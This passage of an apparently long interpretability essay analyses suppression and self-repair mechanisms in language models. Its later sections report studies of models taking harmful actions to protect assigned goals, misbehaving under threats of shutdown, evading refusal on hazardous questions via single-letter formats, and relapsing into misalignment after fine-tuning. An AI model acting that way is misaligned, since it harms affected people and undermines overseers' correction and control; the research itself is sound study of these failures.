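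One control tested whether backups defend the model's answer. Its primary set was the 16 sets of three heads, out of 5,000 random ones, whose removal most closely matched removal of the name movers in damage to the task, effect on the output and depth. If the backup heads responded to a threat to the correct answer, they should have become more important in these cases too. They did not, and the method ranked a known backup above another head only 40% of the time. The backups respond to the loss of particular signals, not to damage in general.

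### Repair in larger and compressed models

Standing suppression and backup responses can both contribute to the same repair, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much comes from each. They studied the Mary-and-John task because they wanted to know why compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or deleting parts of it, hurts some models more than others. They damaged the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result into an exact sum:

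$$\text{harm at the output} = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the contribution the damaged heads lost. $R$ is the release, or how much less the copy-suppressing heads now subtract. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppressing heads ordinarily reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.41 logits. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads weakened this suppression by 0.32 logits. This release accounted for about a third of the total repair of 0.97 logits, close to the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Other components supplied 0.51 logits, and normalization supplied the small remainder. Release is limited to the amount the suppressing heads ordinarily subtract. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more retrieval heads, the other components contributed at least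 twice as much as the release.

The balance changes with size. The table compares the smallest and largest of six Pythia models.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the correct name in the ordinary run | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of a 0.5-logit loss that released suppression restored | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Fall in the output after that loss | none (a rise of 0.05) | 0.38 logits |
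| Share of the loss that reached the output when the heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits | 55% | 91% |

The smaller model repaired itself better largely because it had been suppressing its own answers more before the damage. This fits poorly with the idea that self-repair is a defence, since a more capable model should protect its answers better. The last row shows the same contrast under a form of compression as well as complete removal, but the researchers left the copy-suppressing heads uncompressed. Damaging those heads too could change the amount of repair.

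The low figure for release in the 12B model may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues counted. They classed two heads in each model as copy suppressors, and larger models may spread suppression over more heads. But any such suppression would have shown up in the response of the other heads, and their net response in the 12B model was also small, at 0.07 logits. Holding the most responsive of these heads at their ordinary outputs increased the harm by about 0.30 logits, so some heads must have been making up for the damage while others added to it.

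The study also offers evidence about why the suppression exists. In the four smaller models, the logit lens shows the preference for the correct name rising above its final value partway through the layers and then falling. In the two largest models, it peaks at the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and need late suppression to correct it. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of the overshoot. This correlation fits both the calibration view and the claim that suppressors form as corrections, but the researchers did not manipulate either quantity. The size of the overshoot also depended on how they read out the intermediate predictions.

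### Recovery from steering in mid-answer

All these experiments examine a single predicted token. Over a longer answer, a model can behave in a way that looks much more like a reaction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. At every token, they added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream, a technique called activation steering. With a vector for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

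The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the restart led to a better answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures exclude any answers in which a model drifted back to the topic without saying so.

The model's own off-topic text is enough to make it restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings from steered runs into a fresh run without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of these cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. It therefore does not need to detect that someone has changed its activations. A fixed coupling to the steering vector doesn't explain the restart, because it would weaken the effect of steering from the first token, not after several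 sentences.

The model's behaviour after the restart is harder to explain. It may stay on topic because its most recent text is on topic. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length, taken from an unsteered answer, and scored the relevance of what it wrote next. The average score was 8.7 without the passage, 30.4 with it, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

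A counterweight that responds only to the steering vector can't explain the other half, because the steering was equally strong in all three conditions. The model's own correction must differ from the borrowed passage in some way that matters. Its wording may give clearer guidance than a generic passage, for example by stating that the earlier text was wrong, or the act of correcting may engage other components. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the number of restarts by 25%, while switching off random features did not. But this result concerns whether the model restarts, not how it stays on topic afterwards. Giving the steered model a correction written by a different model would test whether the wording matters.

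Models also resist steering without saying so, and a passive explanation is more promising for this kind of resistance. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions that ordinary text produces, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. When the researchers fed artificial activations into Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, later layers gradually made those activations behave more like natural ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one such region for refusing and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region made the model decline a harmless request.

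Unlike the dose law, this account allows a threshold. A ball in a bowl rolls back after a small push, but a slightly larger push can send it over the rim and into the next bowl. Fixed weights can therefore produce a threshold without anything that monitors for damage. If someone finds a component that switches on only after an ablation, the threshold alone won't show that the component is defending a goal.

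Recovery also doesn't require training on damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, and the models still often predicted the right number after some of the earlier ones had been corrupted. The fault was in the input rather than in a component, but the result shows how a network can become robust to faults it never saw in training.

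### What is left of the goal-conflict view

Self-repair now looks like poor evidence that parts of a model protect an outcome, though it was the most natural evidence for this. Many of the components that seem to restore the correct answer after damage work against it the rest of the time. They have the same couplings in models without instruction tuning, so a conflict between pretraining and later objectives can't have produced them. In GPT-2 Small, the backup components did not respond to other damage that hurt the answer about as much.

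A fixed slope doesn't count against the weak version of the view, which needs only opposing computations, because the slope describes how two components are connected and not which objective produced the connection. For the same reason, the dose law can't be used to choose between the calibration and training-artifact views. A head that corrects overconfidence and a head left over from an early stage of training would both subtract less when the signal they oppose is smaller.

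Refusal is the most important case still to be settled. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that the refusals that return after researchers erase a model's refusal direction are also caused by the release of standing counterweights, but they did not test this. Researchers could run the same experiment on the refusal suppression heads in reasoning models, strengthening and weakening the refusal signal in steps and measuring how strongly the heads oppose it. If the opposition grows with the signal, the heads are counterweights. If they subtract the same amount whatever the signal, they are a constant bias towards answering. If the opposition jumps suddenly, researchers would need to look more closely at what triggers it.

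Even a clean result from measuring the couplings within a single token's computation would not rule out a reaction to earlier text. The steered Llama model reacted to its own off-topic text, which it could read like any other part of the conversation. A model working on a long task can likewise read that one approach has failed and try another.

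## Whether a component opposes a task or only one answer

A fixed coupling can explain when a component's opposition rises and falls, but not what the component opposes. The three views differ on this too. A component with its own aim should work towards the same outcome in different settings. For example, a head that aimed to make the model fail would make the right answer less likely whether the question was about numbers, antonyms or capital cities. A general mechanism would perform the same operation on every task, helping on some and hurting on others, as copy suppression does in GPT-2 Small.

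### Writers and cancellers on a hidden rule

The cancellers in Pythia are a good test case because they lower the scores of correct answers. Each prompt in Han-yu Wang's experiments shows four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labels each pair A or B according to a hidden rule, and asks for the label of a fifth pair. In the *hierarchical* family, the rule depends on whether the first number is above 3, the second number is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the two numbers are equal. In the *modular* family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, for six settings in total.

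Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads per setting. These were heads whose direct effect on the answer depended on the example labels, along with those that had the largest direct effects in either direction. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same fifth pair of numbers but examples that followed different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Wang measured it on the original prompt ($R_{clean}$), on the prompt with the other rule ($R_{corr}$), and on the second prompt with one head's direct contribution taken from the first ($R_{direct}$). The head's score is the average over pairs of

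$$d = \frac{R_{direct} - R_{corr}}{R_{clean} - R_{corr}}$$

Suppose changing the rule moves the preference from +1 to −1. If restoring a head's original contribution moves the preference back to −0.6, the head scores 0.2. If it moves the preference further away, to −1.2, the head scores −0.1. Statistically reliable heads that score at least 0.05 are writers, and those that score −0.05 or less are cancellers. A head that pushes equally hard towards A on both prompts scores zero. Across the six settings, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

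Wang then zeroed each group of heads on 500 new prompts per setting. Zeroing the cancellers raised the preference for the correct label by 0.13 to 0.29 nats (natural-log units), and zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, the two effects were +0.29 and −0.25. Zeroing all 14 heads together changed the average preference by 0.00, so that average alone would have hidden both effects.

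The table shows accuracy in per cent, with "averaged" standing for mean ablation.

| Setting | Unmodified | Cancellers zeroed | Cancellers averaged | Writers averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 43.0 | 59.2 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
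| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 64.4 |

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, or 12 to 34 more correct answers out of 500. Averaging them had a less consistent effect, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. On the modular task, averaging the writers also raised accuracy, although it lowered the average preference for the correct label. Averaging both groups raised accuracy in all six settings.

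These accuracies are hard to interpret because the models barely do the tasks. If the prompts draw the rules and numbers evenly, always answering B would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task, and always giving the label for "not divisible" would be right about 71% of the time on the modular task. None of the unmodified models beats those figures. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy by moving the model towards the more common label, without making it better at inferring the rule.

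The change in preference for the correct label is better evidence, because replacing a head's output with its average across prompts keeps any constant push towards one label and removes only the part that varies. Doing this to the cancellers still raised the preference by 0.09 to 0.29 nats, so the varying part of their output works against the correct label.

But "correct" here means correct under the hidden rule, which the examples don't always determine. In Wang's illustration, (3, 5) and (4, 5) are labelled A, (1, 2) and (2, 3) are labelled B, and the model has to label (6, 3). The intended rule is that the sum is above 7, which gives A. The examples fit "the second number is above 3" equally well, which gives B. On such a prompt, a head that lowers A may be supporting another reasonable reading of the examples.

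### The same heads on antonyms and capitals

The cancellers Wang selected on one rule family also worked against the correct label on the other. In all six transfer tests, zeroing them raised the model's preference for the correct label. Both families used the same prompt format and the same two labels, though, so this is only a small change of setting.

Wang also tested the 410M model's heads on two vocabulary tasks, again with four examples in each prompt. On country capitals, zeroing the cancellers from either rule family raised the correct answer's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23. On antonyms, zeroing the cancellers from the hierarchical task lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so the same heads that oppose the right answer on capitals strongly support it on antonyms. If the other logits stayed the same, that drop would divide the odds of the correct antonym by almost five.

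The reversal probably comes from only a few of the heads. The 410M model has six cancellers on the hierarchical task, and three of them are also its only cancellers on the modular task. Zeroing those three changed the antonym logit by +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The large drop must therefore depend on the other three heads, alone or in combination with the shared ones. Zeroing only head 11.4, the strongest canceller by direct logit attribution on both rule tasks, caused a drop of just 0.07.

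The small increases on capitals are less certain than the large drop on antonyms. Wang measured the correct answer's logit without subtracting a competing answer's, so the final normalization may have raised it along with many other logits.

Even so, the antonym result counts against the idea that this group's function is to prevent correct answers. Nothing in Pythia's training on text prediction would have rewarded a narrower function that fits the result, such as making the model fail at rule tasks with two labels.

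### Heads that seemed to oppose the truth

Researchers have misidentified an attention head's target before. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models example questions with correct or incorrect answers. Predictions decoded from early layers were similar in both cases but diverged after a critical layer, and accuracy with the incorrect examples kept falling in later layers. The researchers traced part of this effect to *false induction heads*, which are heads in late layers that attend to and copy false information from the examples. Ablating these heads reduced the effect.

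False induction heads can contribute to untruthful answers, but *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how models learn off-by-one addition from examples, warns that zeroing them, or the related heads it identifies, could damage useful abilities. It found that these heads contributed positively on a cipher task and on addition in base 8. In base 8, 5 + 4 is written 11, so a model has to follow its examples to give an answer that would be wrong in ordinary arithmetic. Following the examples can therefore produce a false answer or a correct one, depending on what the examples are for.

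Researchers seem to have made a similar mistake about heads that favour remembered facts over false statements in the prompt. Francesco Ortu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these heads help by suppressing the copying of false words. But Campregher and colleagues found, by amplifying the heads, that heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 and three heads in Pythia-6.9B suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false. When the prompt stated the correct answer and the researchers amplified these heads tenfold, the model gave that answer less than 70% of the time. Most of its other answers were "the" or "also".

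The effect of wording also suggests that the heads oppose copying rather than detect falsehoods. When the false statement and the question had the same sentence structure, fivefold amplification raised GPT-2's count of true answers to 5,032 out of 10,000. With one combination of different structures, the same amplification raised the count from 2,186 to 7,651. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences make copying stronger, so the heads have more to overcome. There is no obvious reason why a falsehood detector would depend on sentence structure.

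In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the false word for some categories of answer, such as locations, languages or organisations, and the remembered fact for others. Their effects averaged close to zero over all the prompts, so a search based on averages would have missed them, even though head 24.5 often had a large effect on individual prompts. In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength across categories, but each favoured the same kind of answer, false or remembered, in all of them. Campregher and colleagues think larger models may have more specialised heads, but comparing two models from different families can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

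### Suppression that follows an instruction

"Madrid" is the right answer when a model is asked for the capital of Spain, but when it is asked which city is not the capital, a component has to work against that answer for the model to do the task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions like these. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

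The researchers traced the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 12B. At the last token of the prompt, negation shifts the residual stream in a similar direction whatever the answer is. Subtracting this direction in a middle layer brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift has three later effects:

- heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to the words it depends on, such as "Spain";
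- other heads attend more to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of";
- some MLP neurons promote a favoured alternative of that type, such as "Paris".

Reducing support for an answer differs from copy suppression. A retrieval head such as 31.13 normally supports "Madrid" and supports it less under negation, without writing against it. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small make the name movers attend less to "John". A model can therefore suppress an answer without any component that has a negative effect on that answer's logit.

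Yoon and colleagues conclude that negation fails when this correction is too weak. Head 31.13's attention to the answer-related words dropped from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases, compared with a drop from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. Models also repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in it. But weak suppression of retrieval can't fully explain the failures, because 94.9% of them remained when the researchers completely removed what the selected heads read from those words. Doubling the changes that negation caused in the selected neurons left 58.6%. Most of the improvement came from strengthening these neurons, which help move the model towards an alternative.

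The neurons also promote much the same alternative whatever the original answer was. If that alternative is "Paris", this works well for a negated question about the capital of Spain but would work badly for one about France. The models repeated the original answer much more often when it was also their usual answer to negated questions. A component that excluded the original answer would have to promote a different alternative in such cases, and these neurons don't do so reliably.

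To strengthen the correction, the researchers trained the model towards an exaggerated version of its own response to negation. If $z$ are its logits on the ordinary question and $z^{neg}$ those on the negated one, the target is

$$\tilde z = z + \beta\,(z^{neg} - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 logits on the ordinary question and by 2 on the negated one. Negation has reduced the lead by 4, which isn't enough to change the answer. Doubling this reduction to 8 ($\beta = 2$) puts "Paris" ahead by 2. The method uses a larger $\beta$ when the model was more confident in its original answer. After training on one set of factual questions, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases on five other sets, up from 46.9%, while its average score on general tests fell slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

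*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was told to answer in one word but not to use the most natural one. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. In the high-probability group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap is automatic, since a failure requires the forbidden word to remain likely.

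Rana describes most failures as suppression that fails to take effect in the final layers. The contributions in the last layer suggest that stronger support for the forbidden word matters at least as much as weaker suppression. For words that were very likely without the ban, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, a difference of 0.4. The MLP block raised it by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, a difference of 2.7. The MLP block may be responding to the ban too, so these figures don't show which component failed first.

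### Adding up all the opposition

If suppression can serve a task, the total amount of it in a model says little about whether the model is working against itself. One recent measurement makes this total look alarmingly large. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token are a median of seven times those in favour. The source is Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, and its abstract uses almost the same words. The analysis itself, however, compares the opposing total with the *net* contribution. If $P$ is the supporting total and $Q$ the opposing total, then

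$$N = P - Q, \qquad Q = 7N \;\Rightarrow\; P = 8N$$

Support therefore exceeds opposition by about 8 to 7. If opposition were seven times as large as support, the components would oppose the predicted token overall.

One should also expect near-cancellation from adding up so many small terms. Oskin splits the logit into contributions from single neurons and from single channels of attention heads. The main model in the study has 46,080 of these contributions, and the opposing ones total about 20 times the net. If that many equal contributions had random signs, about 23,000 would oppose the token, while the net would typically equal about 215 contributions, the square root of 46,080. The opposing total would then be roughly a hundred times the net, even if no component had the function of suppressing anything.

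The opposing total also depends on how finely one divides the model. If a head has one channel that adds 5 to a token's logit and another that subtracts 4, its net effect is to add 1, but it adds 4 to the opposing total when the channels are counted separately. The total therefore isn't a count of suppressive heads. It also doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the opposing components, because the remaining components would respond. When Oskin removed the 16 strongest supporting components together, the token's logit fell by only half the sum of their contributions.

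Oskin tested whether the opposition targets particular tokens, using pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X and Y. If models had components that specifically oppose X, those components should lower X's logit especially strongly in the passages where the model predicts Y. In GPT-2, the total opposition to X in those passages was 0.86 times its total support. The ratio was 0.88 for another plausible token and 1.01 for a random token. Removing the eight components that most opposed X raised its logit by 1.6, while removing the eight that most opposed the other plausible token raised that token's logit by 1.8. The other five models gave similar results, and X usually ranked below Y because the components supporting Y were stronger.

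Most of the opposing total therefore seems to be a general feature of how models add up their outputs. The result doesn't rule out specialised suppressors such as head 10.7, which is in one of the models Oskin tested. Copy suppression matters most in a small share of contexts, which a median over ordinary passages can miss, and the analysis divides each GPT-2 head into 64 channels that may look unremarkable one at a time. The cancellers in Pythia are different from this background, because their effects follow the example labels and survived tests on new prompts. (Oskin's 18 models do not include Pythia, whose attention heads and neurons work in parallel within a layer.)

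### Whether cancellers help on ordinary text

A defender of the calibration view can reply, as with head 10.7, that harm on two artificial tasks is unsurprising if the cancellers lower the average loss on the ordinary text that Pythia was trained on.

Wang's results contain some hints that the cancellers work in a similar way. Almost all of head 11.4's negative contribution comes from what it reads at the example labels, the tokens the model might copy as its answer. When Wang kept the head's attention fixed but shuffled what it read between positions, its negative contribution shrank by 82% on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular one. Of the 27 cancellers, 23 have a writer in an earlier layer, so they could be responding to an answer that is already forming. Heads that suppress copies in one setting often do so in others, as the correlation between anti-induction and copy suppression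 showed.

Copy suppression would also explain the reversal on antonyms. On the rule tasks, the right answer is A or B, and both labels usually appear in the examples. On antonyms, the right answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt, while the word in the question does and is always wrong. Suppressing copied words would therefore tend to hurt performance on the rule tasks and improve it on antonyms. But copy suppression doesn't easily explain the small increases on capitals, where the right answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt either, unless normalization caused them. It also doesn't explain why the cancellers oppose the correct label in particular. The unmodified models are wrong about 40% to 45% of the time, and a head that lowered whichever label the model favoured would help in those cases.

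Applying McDougall and colleagues' weight test to the cancellers would show whether they tend to lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. A more direct test of the calibration view would be to ablate them on ordinary text and compare the change in loss with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. A clearly larger increase in loss would mean that the cancellers are useful on the kind of text Pythia was trained on, and that their harm on the rule tasks is a side effect. If the loss stayed the same or fell, the training-artifact view would become more plausible, because the cancellers would be lowering correct answers without measurable benefit. Wang reports no test on ordinary text, so the only sign of a benefit so far is that a few of these heads support antonyms.

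## What each view predicts about alignment failures

According to the calibration view, the harm that Pythia's cancellers do on artificial tasks may be a side effect of something useful. The same reasoning extends to alignment failures, in which a trained model acts against its developers' intentions. The three views have different implications for when these failures happen and how to find them.

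### Deriving the predictions

On the calibration view, a suppressor subtracts the amount that minimises average loss over the training data, so it should raise the loss on inputs where the signal it opposes is right much more often than in training. In the earlier example, copied words were right 70% of the time, and suppression lowered their probability from 95% to 70%. On prompts where copying is right 99% of the time, the same suppression raises the average loss from 0.08 to 0.37. Removing the suppressor would lower the loss on those prompts but raise it on ordinary text.

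The training-artifact view predicts that failures depend on the order of training. In the earlier example, a head adds 3 to a logit and a suppressor subtracts 2. If fine-tuning or compression halved the suppressor's output, the total would double from 1 to 2, and the early habit would become more visible although nothing had reinforced it. An audit of one checkpoint may also be a poor guide to another. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced Pythia 160M's internal state at the second "John" with random noise, the preference for the correct name rose by 0.92 logits at the model's lowest point in training and fell by 4.13 logits at the end.

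The goal-conflict view holds that objectives compete inside the model, so it predicts that failures depend on how much is at stake for each objective. The model should choose harmful actions more often when its assigned goal is more important, and less often when the harm is worse. Removing a suppressor should change what the model does when its objectives conflict, but not much else. The strong version also predicts that a model will reach the same outcome by another route when someone blocks the usual one.

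| | Calibration view | Training-artifact view | Goal-conflict view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where failures should appear | Unusual inputs, where the suppressed signal is right more often than in training | Behaviours that early training promoted and later training offset | Prompts that set objectives against each other, depending on the stakes |
| Effect of removing the suppressor on ordinary performance | Lasting damage, unless a new suppressor forms | Damage that brief retraining repairs without a new suppressor | Little change where objectives agree |
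| Effect of further training or compression | Training shifts suppression to fit the new data; compression that weakens the suppressor causes overconfidence | Either can undo the correction, so the older behaviour returns | Either can shift the balance between objectives wherever they conflict |
| What an auditor should measure | How often the suppressed answer is right in training and in actual use | The same behaviour at several checkpoints and after every update | Failure rates as the stakes change and the format stays fixed |

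The same failure can fit several views, because fine-tuning may shift the balance between two objectives only on unusual prompts. The effect of removing a suppressor would best distinguish the views, but studies of alignment failures rarely measure this effect on ordinary text.

### Repairing and undoing refusals with further training

Researchers can use the late drop in refusal score to choose safety examples for retraining. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* scores each harmful prompt by $I - I'$, where $I$ is the refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score just before the answer. From about 40,000 examples, the researchers picked the 700 with the largest drops and fine-tuned the two distilled DeepSeek models on them. They compared this with training on all the examples, on a set chosen by keyword rules, and on a set chosen by a separate judge model. The table gives the percentage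 of harmful answers after training.

| Training examples | Number | Plain requests, 8B | Plain requests, 7B | Disguised requests, 8B | Disguised requests, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drop | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

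Using the 700 examples achieved 76% to 93% of the reduction from full training. It also lowered scores on one test of general knowledge by only 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for full training.

The comparison doesn't show that the drop is a good way to choose examples, because it includes no random set of 700. Safety training may have steeply diminishing returns, in which case almost any 700 examples would do nearly as well. A large drop also requires a high initial score, so the method favours prompts that the probe already rates as likely refusals. Training on 700 prompts with equally high scores but small drops would show whether the drop itself matters.

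The result suggests that these models needed little further training to refuse. Under the training-artifact view, small updates should have large effects. The weak goal-conflict view is also compatible with the result, if the refusal signal needed only a little more support. A general increase in refusals would produce the same table, and the comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include harmless requests. Measuring the refusal suppression heads before and after retraining would help show whether they weakened or the signal they oppose grew.

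Further training can also make a model less safe. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. This fine-tuning suppressed some safety-related features. When the researchers strengthened one such feature in each model trained on medical data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama, from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. Models trained on security data were harder to repair.

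These results fit the training-artifact prediction that an update can weaken a safeguard without erasing it. But strengthening a feature for polite caution might improve any misbehaving model, whether or not fine-tuning had suppressed that feature. The same study found that the features best able to cause misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 were not reliable targets for correcting it, so a component that can cause a failure may not be the one causing it in a given model.

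According to the survey *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), one paper proves that a model can pass every behavioural safety test and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. The proof doesn't show that such updates are common, but it still supports repeating an audit after each update, as the training-artifact view recommends.

### Multiple-choice questions and refusal

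WMDP is a safety test with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares answers to these questions with answers to open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. The test score therefore measures a model's knowledge but not whether the model would refuse to share it.

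The cause is the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refuses when they are open-ended, the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 when the options were listed without this instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05.

In Llama, the correct letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18. The probability of "I" grew gradually from about layer 11 in the open-ended version, but stayed near zero throughout with the letter instruction. With that instruction, the model's activations also aligned with the refusal direction only about a third as strongly as on the open-ended questions, close to the level for harmless requests. A refusal hardly forms here, unlike in the distilled models, so there may be little for any component to suppress.

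The researchers then removed the attention heads that most increased the scores of the answer letters. In Llama, the first word of a refusal became more likely, though still uncommon, while removing random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, removing the heads did less to displace the letters, and refusal barely returned. The Llama result could have occurred even if these heads do not act against refusal, because probabilities sum to 1 and lowering the letters' scores makes every other word more likely, including "I". The heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter starts to lead. Comparing "I" with other words that could open an answer, such as "The", would show whether "I" gained more than they did.

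The calibration view can explain this failure as an error on an unusual input, if safety training contained few harmful questions that had to be answered with a single letter. The goal-conflict view can describe it as a conflict between following a format and refusing. But a question is equally dangerous with or without answer options, and Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of questions that it refused most of the time in open form. The outcome here therefore depends much more on the format than on the danger.

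### Weighing a goal against a harm

Stakes matter more in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, which paired 14 goals with 18 harms in 252 conflicts. In each, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to choose between losing an assigned goal and doing something harmful to keep it. The researchers first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms. This gave each goal an importance score $G_i$ and each harm a severity score $H_j$ without ever pairing the two. They then tested whether these scores predicted $D_{ij}$, the logit of the harmful option minus the logit of refusing:

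$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

If $\alpha$ is zero and both weights are 1, a goal with importance 2 and a harm with severity 3 give $D = -1$, or a 27% chance of the harmful choice. Raising the goal's importance to 4 gives $D = 1$, or a 73% chance. In this model, changing the goal's importance shifts $D$ by the same amount however severe the harm is.

The formula explained 55.8% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. Goals alone explained 23.4%, and harms alone explained 30.2%. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm raised the formula's figure only to 59.2%. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and each harm instead, without any interaction, raised it to 81.0%, so much of what the formula missed was also additive.

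These choices don't require a competing internal component, because a single computation can subtract a severity score from an importance score. Two opposing components would also produce a sum, even if one were a counterweight. Additive weighing is therefore consistent with the weak version of the goal-conflict view but doesn't support the strong one.

How the conflicts were presented also had a large effect. In one-turn scenarios based on 94 of the conflicts, the model chose harm in 47.8% of free-text answers and 73.8% of answers when it had to use a tool call (a structured command to software). The researchers then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox. There, the model chose harm 45.3% of the time when the prompt spelled out the harmful option, 25.4% when the model had to work out that option itself, and 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant messages.

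The low figure in the last version comes mostly from runs that reached no decision. The harmful rate is a product,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decision})$$

and only about 16% of those runs ended in either harm or refusal. Among them, about 17.5% ended in harm, which gives the overall 2.8%. An auditor who read 2.8% as a sign of frequent refusal would be wrong, and a more capable agent that found the messages might behave quite differently.

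*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a threat affects the behaviour of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of its 35 workplace scenarios, an agent learns of a threat, such as its own shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. Other versions of the scenarios remove the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for five of the models.

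| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the threat lowered the rate of misconduct in seven of the ten models, as the goal-conflict view predicts. It raised the rate in GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero throughout. Much of the misconduct remained without any threat, so protecting a goal can't be the whole explanation. Some of the misconduct may not involve weighing anything. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of responses but showed full awareness of the situation in only 30%, so it misbehaved without showing full awareness in at least about a quarter of its responses.

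### Two errors an auditor can make

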